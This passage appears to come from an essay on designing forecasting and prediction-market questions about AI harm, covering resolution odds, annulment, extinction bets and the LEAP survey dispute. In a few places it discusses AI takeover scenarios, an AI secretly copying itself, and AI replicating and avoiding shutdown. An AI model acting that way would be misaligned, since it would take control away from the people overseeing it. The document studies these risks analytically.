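Labour's share of income has stayed near 60% for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues, so a five-point fall would be a large change. Monopolies or weaker unions could also cause such a fall, so forecasters should give separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress. The question doesn't measure who makes decisions, since people could keep their wages while AI runs their companies, or lose their wages but keep control as shareholders.

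> Will a national audit office in a G7 country report by the end of 2032 that officials in a programme that decides at least 100,000 cases a year changed fewer than 1% of an AI system's recommendations, less than half the rate at which they changed recommendations by human staff?

This question comes closer to measuring control, and the comparison with human staff provides a baseline. If supervisors had always approved 99.5% of their colleagues' recommendations, approving 99.6% of an AI's would mean little. But officials may change fewer recommendations because the AI makes fewer mistakes. The question also leaves out decisions by ministers and company boards, and it might resolve "no" only because no auditor checked.

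> Will the average "functioning of government" score of the US, Germany, Japan, the UK, India, France, Italy and Canada be at least 0.5 points lower in the EIU's index for 2035 than in its index for 2025?

Averaging eight countries limits the effect of events in any one of them. The American score in this category fell from 6.43 to 5.71 in 2025, which would lower the average by only 0.09. Forecasters should again give separate answers for slow and rapid progress. The question's main weakness is that the score could rise even as people lose control, because Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-run governments to look efficient, with better services and less petty corruption. A higher score would therefore be poor evidence against their theory, unless auditors also found that officials still regularly overruled the AI.

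The loss would be an existential catastrophe in Kulveit and colleagues' sense only if it were permanent, and none of the questions tests that. Labour's share of GDP, for example, could fall by 2035 and recover by 2045.

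## Why many of these questions resolve ambiguously or never

People could lose control of their institutions permanently without anyone ever being able to prove it. Most questions about AI harm have a milder version of this problem. Before a question can correctly resolve yes, AI has to cause the harm, somebody has to document it before the deadline, investigators or reporters have to attribute it to AI, and the judge has to accept their evidence. The chance of all this is

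P(harm) × P(documented in time) × P(attributed to AI) × P(judge accepts),

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI causes a disaster large enough to count, an 80% chance that someone documents it in time and a 60% chance that they attribute it to AI. If the judge always accepts such evidence, the chance of a correct "yes" is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 19%. If the judge accepts it 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 17%.

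Questions can also resolve yes by mistake. One about a driverless crash might have done so after the 2021 Tesla accident near Houston. If this happens 5% of the time when AI hasn't caused a disaster, it raises the chance of a "yes" resolution by 0.6 × 5%, or three percentage points. If the judge always accepts the evidence, a "yes" share is then worth about 22% of its payout, although the chance of the disaster is 40%.

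For rare disasters, the market price can be higher than the actual probability. If the chance of the disaster is 1% and the rate of mistaken "yes" resolutions is also 1%, the price should be about 1.5%, and two-thirds of the "yes" resolutions would be wrong.

A question can resolve "no" even when AI did cause a disaster. In the first example, there would still be a 27% chance after a "no" that AI had caused the disaster. Slow investigations make this kind of error more likely, because unproven cases normally resolve "no". If a disaster is equally likely at any point in a three-year window and investigators need 18 months, they will finish before the window closes only half the time.

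Metaculus allows some questions with a burden of proof that favours "no", as long as there is a clear way for them to resolve as either "yes" or "no". A question like "Has an AI ever secretly copied itself?" is worse because it has no clear way to resolve "no", so it can realistically only resolve "yes" or be annulled.

### How often platforms annul questions

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) put Metaculus' historical annulment rate at about 8%. They also had an expert check 100 questions that AI agents had written. The expert annulled three because the necessary data was unavailable, in one case because a US government shutdown had stopped its collection. Those questions all had deadlines within about three months. Questions about AI harm often run for years and rely on sources that companies or governments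 can change, so their annulment rate is probably higher.

AI judges might annul fewer questions, but not always for good reasons. Bosse and colleagues found that their Gemini 3 Pro agents would not have annulled any of 1,499 questions, because they tended to rely on search snippets without checking whether the question allowed those sources.

Clear examples of annulled questions about AI harm are hard to find, partly because many of these questions haven't reached their deadlines. The closest case is probably the survey question about OpenAI's persuasion rating, which became impossible to answer fairly when the company dropped the category.

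Forecasters can predict whether a question will resolve ambiguously. Metaculus (2022) asked this about another of its questions, on Russian troops in Kyiv. The community gave ambiguous resolution a 50% chance, and the question did resolve ambiguously. Pairing a question about AI harm with a similar companion question would help readers distinguish doubts about whether the harm will occur from doubts about the question's wording.

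In Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, the user dreev warns that creators can cheat by cancelling a market. A creator could bet heavily on "yes" and, if the event doesn't happen, argue about ambiguities and then resolve the market N/A, which gives everyone their money back. As a rule of thumb, dreev suggests that N/A may be fair if the ambiguity was equally likely however events turned out.

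Questions about AI harm usually fail that test, because people mostly argue about AI's role after something has gone wrong. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a clear "yes", a 20% chance of a borderline disaster and a 60% chance of nothing. If the creator cancels borderline cases, the price should be 20/80, or 25%. If the creator resolves them at 50%, the price should be 30%.

### Questions that outlast their forecasters

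Tamay's Ragnarök question about AI opened in October 2018 and closes on 1 January 2100. In March 2025 it had 384 forecasters and a median of 30%, with a range around it from 10% to 67%. The question is conditional on a catastrophe, so if none occurs, Metaculus would normally annul it. Metaculus users put the chance of a catastrophe this century at 33%, so by their estimate there is about a two-thirds chance that these forecasts will never be scored.

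Long horizons also discourage traders from correcting prices. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* points out that even people who expect "no" can earn better returns elsewhere. In a market on human extinction by 2040, a "no" share that costs 90 and pays 100 earns only about 0.8% a year, so "yes" could stay at 10% even if almost every trader thought that was far too high.

### Betting on extinction

Nobody can collect winnings from a correct prediction of human extinction. Buying "yes" and holding it can only lose money, so if traders cared only about profit, the price would fall towards zero however great the danger. In practice, many people trade to express an opinion. A commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI doom markets* called such markets "mana-weighted polls", after Manifold's play money, mana.

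Some Manifold markets have rules for human extinction that nobody would be left to apply. *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying* resolves N/A if every human dies. *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* requires someone to work out whose AI was "most causally responsible".

Extinction also distorts the prices of smaller disasters, because it cancels bets on them too. According to *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with*, the most a trader should pay for a "yes" share is the event's probability assuming that humanity survives:

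P(*E* | survival) = P(*E*) × [1 − P(*X* | *E*)] / [1 − P(*X*)]

where *E* is the event and *X* is extinction before the market settles. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 30% chance that AI kills at least a million people by 2050, including a 10% chance that it kills everyone. The share is worth 0.3 × (2/3) / 0.9, or 22%.

Yudkowsky made a similar point about Manifold's market on whether AI would kill more than 5% of humans before 2030. He expected most disasters of that size to kill everyone, leaving few cases in which Manifold could still settle the market.

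Yudkowsky tried to get around the problem with a market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030. It resolves N/A in 2027, before the outcome is known, so traders are betting on how the price will move. Someone who buys "yes" at 10% and sells at 20% makes a profit they can use until then. But when a market resolves N/A, Manifold reverses every trade and takes back even profits that people have cashed out. In early 2025 the price was 13%, compared with 5% for an ordinary market on the same outcome. The incentives may explain the difference, or Yudkowsky's market may have attracted more people who share his views.

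Another solution is to pay the pessimist in advance. In a bet announced on his blog, the economist Bryan Caplan (2017) gave Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world before 2030. Under the terms, Caplan wins if biological humans are still "running around" on the Earth's surface, which anyone could check.

The bet works much like a loan at 5.5% a year above inflation, and Caplan described it as primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below that. In a comment on the post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage either if the world ended. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed elsewhere at 2% above inflation, the bet was a more expensive way to raise $100, however likely he thought doom was. The terms don't show his estimate of the danger, and he proposed the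 bet partly as a joke about Caplan's record of winning bets.

The economist Robin Hanson has suggested trading tickets to refuges from a disaster, which would be most valuable if the disaster happened. *Futarchy, xrisks and near misses* points out that someone who bets on a disaster would still profit only if it occurred.

### Definitions that no one could check

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked 22 people for the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median was 20% among participants concerned about AI and 0.12% among the sceptics. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which global GDP stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years. This definition separates a permanent collapse from one that humanity recovers from,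 but nobody could confirm that a collapse qualified until a million years after it began.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeovers. He thought AIs in power would probably run a fast-growing economy and keep some humans alive. They could kill billions of people and take nearly all resources, yet leave more than a million people alive. They could also gain power peacefully by earning most of the world's wealth. Someone who shared his view and gave existential catastrophe from AI takeover a 20% chance should have answered about 5%.

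The researchers replied that they had wanted a broader definition that included an "unrecoverable dystopia", but couldn't write satisfactory resolution criteria for it. Their concerned advisers thought that extinction and collapse covered enough of the risk. The researchers had also asked for the chance that more than 60% of humans would die within five years, an outcome that survivors could check. The concerned group's median forecast was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, a 32-fold difference, compared with about 170-fold on the question about extinction or collapse.

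Greenblatt suggested asking whether the AIs in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. The researchers thought this was a helpful direction. The question would cover peaceful takeovers, but a judge would have to assess a power the AIs might never use. Greenblatt added that the question should exclude AIs people had intended as their successors, unless those AIs turned out to have seriously wrong goals.

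Questions that resolve sooner are easier to settle, but their answers may provide little evidence about the distant outcome. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would bring the two groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could replicate itself and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

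### Judges and percentages

For its most important questions, Metaculus can name a Resolution Council, an individual or group whose decision is final. *Long list of AI questions* gives councils more discretion by resolving some questions to a council's "best estimate" of a number. Naming the judges makes the last step of resolution more predictable, because forecasters know whose judgement will count. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority will be right about 90% of the time. But their mistakes won't be independent if they all rely on one company's report. A council also can't recover evidence that a company has deleted.

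Judges can also resolve a question at a percentage, which dreev recommends for many ambiguous outcomes. In the first example, where a "no" left a 27% chance that AI had caused the disaster, a judge could resolve the market at 27%. This would remove the advantage that slow investigations give to "no". But the 27% depends on guesses about how often disasters happen and how often investigators miss them, so traders would partly be betting on the judge's guesses.

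### Forecasting other people's forecasts

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends reciprocal scoring for questions that would take decades to resolve. Researchers randomly assign highly accurate forecasters to two teams and ask each team to predict the other's median forecast. These predictions can be scored within days. If both teams take the task seriously, each should look for the answer the evidence best supports, because the other team will probably find it too. The rules have to stop forecasters from colluding or agreeing on an easy guess.

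This method can't detect a mistake that both teams share. If both put a risk at 0.1% when it is really 10%, they will get excellent scores. The result also depends on who takes part. In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, a prediction of 0.12% would have scored well among the sceptics, while the best prediction among the concerned participants would have been 20%. Karger and colleagues treat such scores as a "silver standard" and would trust them only if they also helped with forecasts that researchers can check against events.

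Question writers can also ask what a future panel will say. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* resolves yes if the median respondent in the next survey of AI experts gives such outcomes more than a 5% chance. The market can resolve without a catastrophe, but it forecasts what experts will believe, and they could be wrong.

### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

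LEAP's question about scenarios for AI progress by 2030 asked forecasters to predict what share of a future panel would choose each scenario. The predicted share for "rapid" was 23%, which LEAP's November 2025 paper mistakenly presented as the probability of rapid progress. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, pointed out that a predicted share doesn't show how confident the forecaster is. Someone who thinks 30% of the panel will choose a scenario should answer 30% whether they are 51% or 99% sure.

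The blogger titotal found that a footnote in the paper described yet another question, about the probability that panellists would choose each scenario. Even a panellist who read the original question correctly had to consider the scoring rule. For example, a panellist might have given rapid progress a 23% chance, and expected 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happened and 20% if it didn't. Under LEAP's squared-error scoring, their best answer would be the weighted average, 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%. If LEAP had scored the absolute error, their best answer would have been 20%, the more likely of the two results. Probably few panellists worked this out during a long survey, and one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question.

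The institute's researchers defended asking about the panel by saying that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and there would then be no objective way to score a direct forecast. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that even a stubborn expert who would call any future "rapid" could usefully predict what the other experts would say. titotal replied that one number can't separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the panel. An answer of 50% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress is as likely as not, or from someone who expects the panel to choose at random.

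By 2 December the institute had corrected the paper and its online announcement. The paper now says the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the problem had no large effect on the main findings, and titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest of the paper. titotal suggested asking directly how likely each scenario is, without scoring the answer, and adding separate, scorable questions about the panel.

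A later LEAP question avoids the confusion between a probability and a share of votes. In spring 2026, the panel estimated the probability that more than half of panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and the median expert said 80% (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The answer still depends on how the panel will behave. An expert who is 90% sure that such an AI will exist could answer 80% because the panel might not agree that it does.
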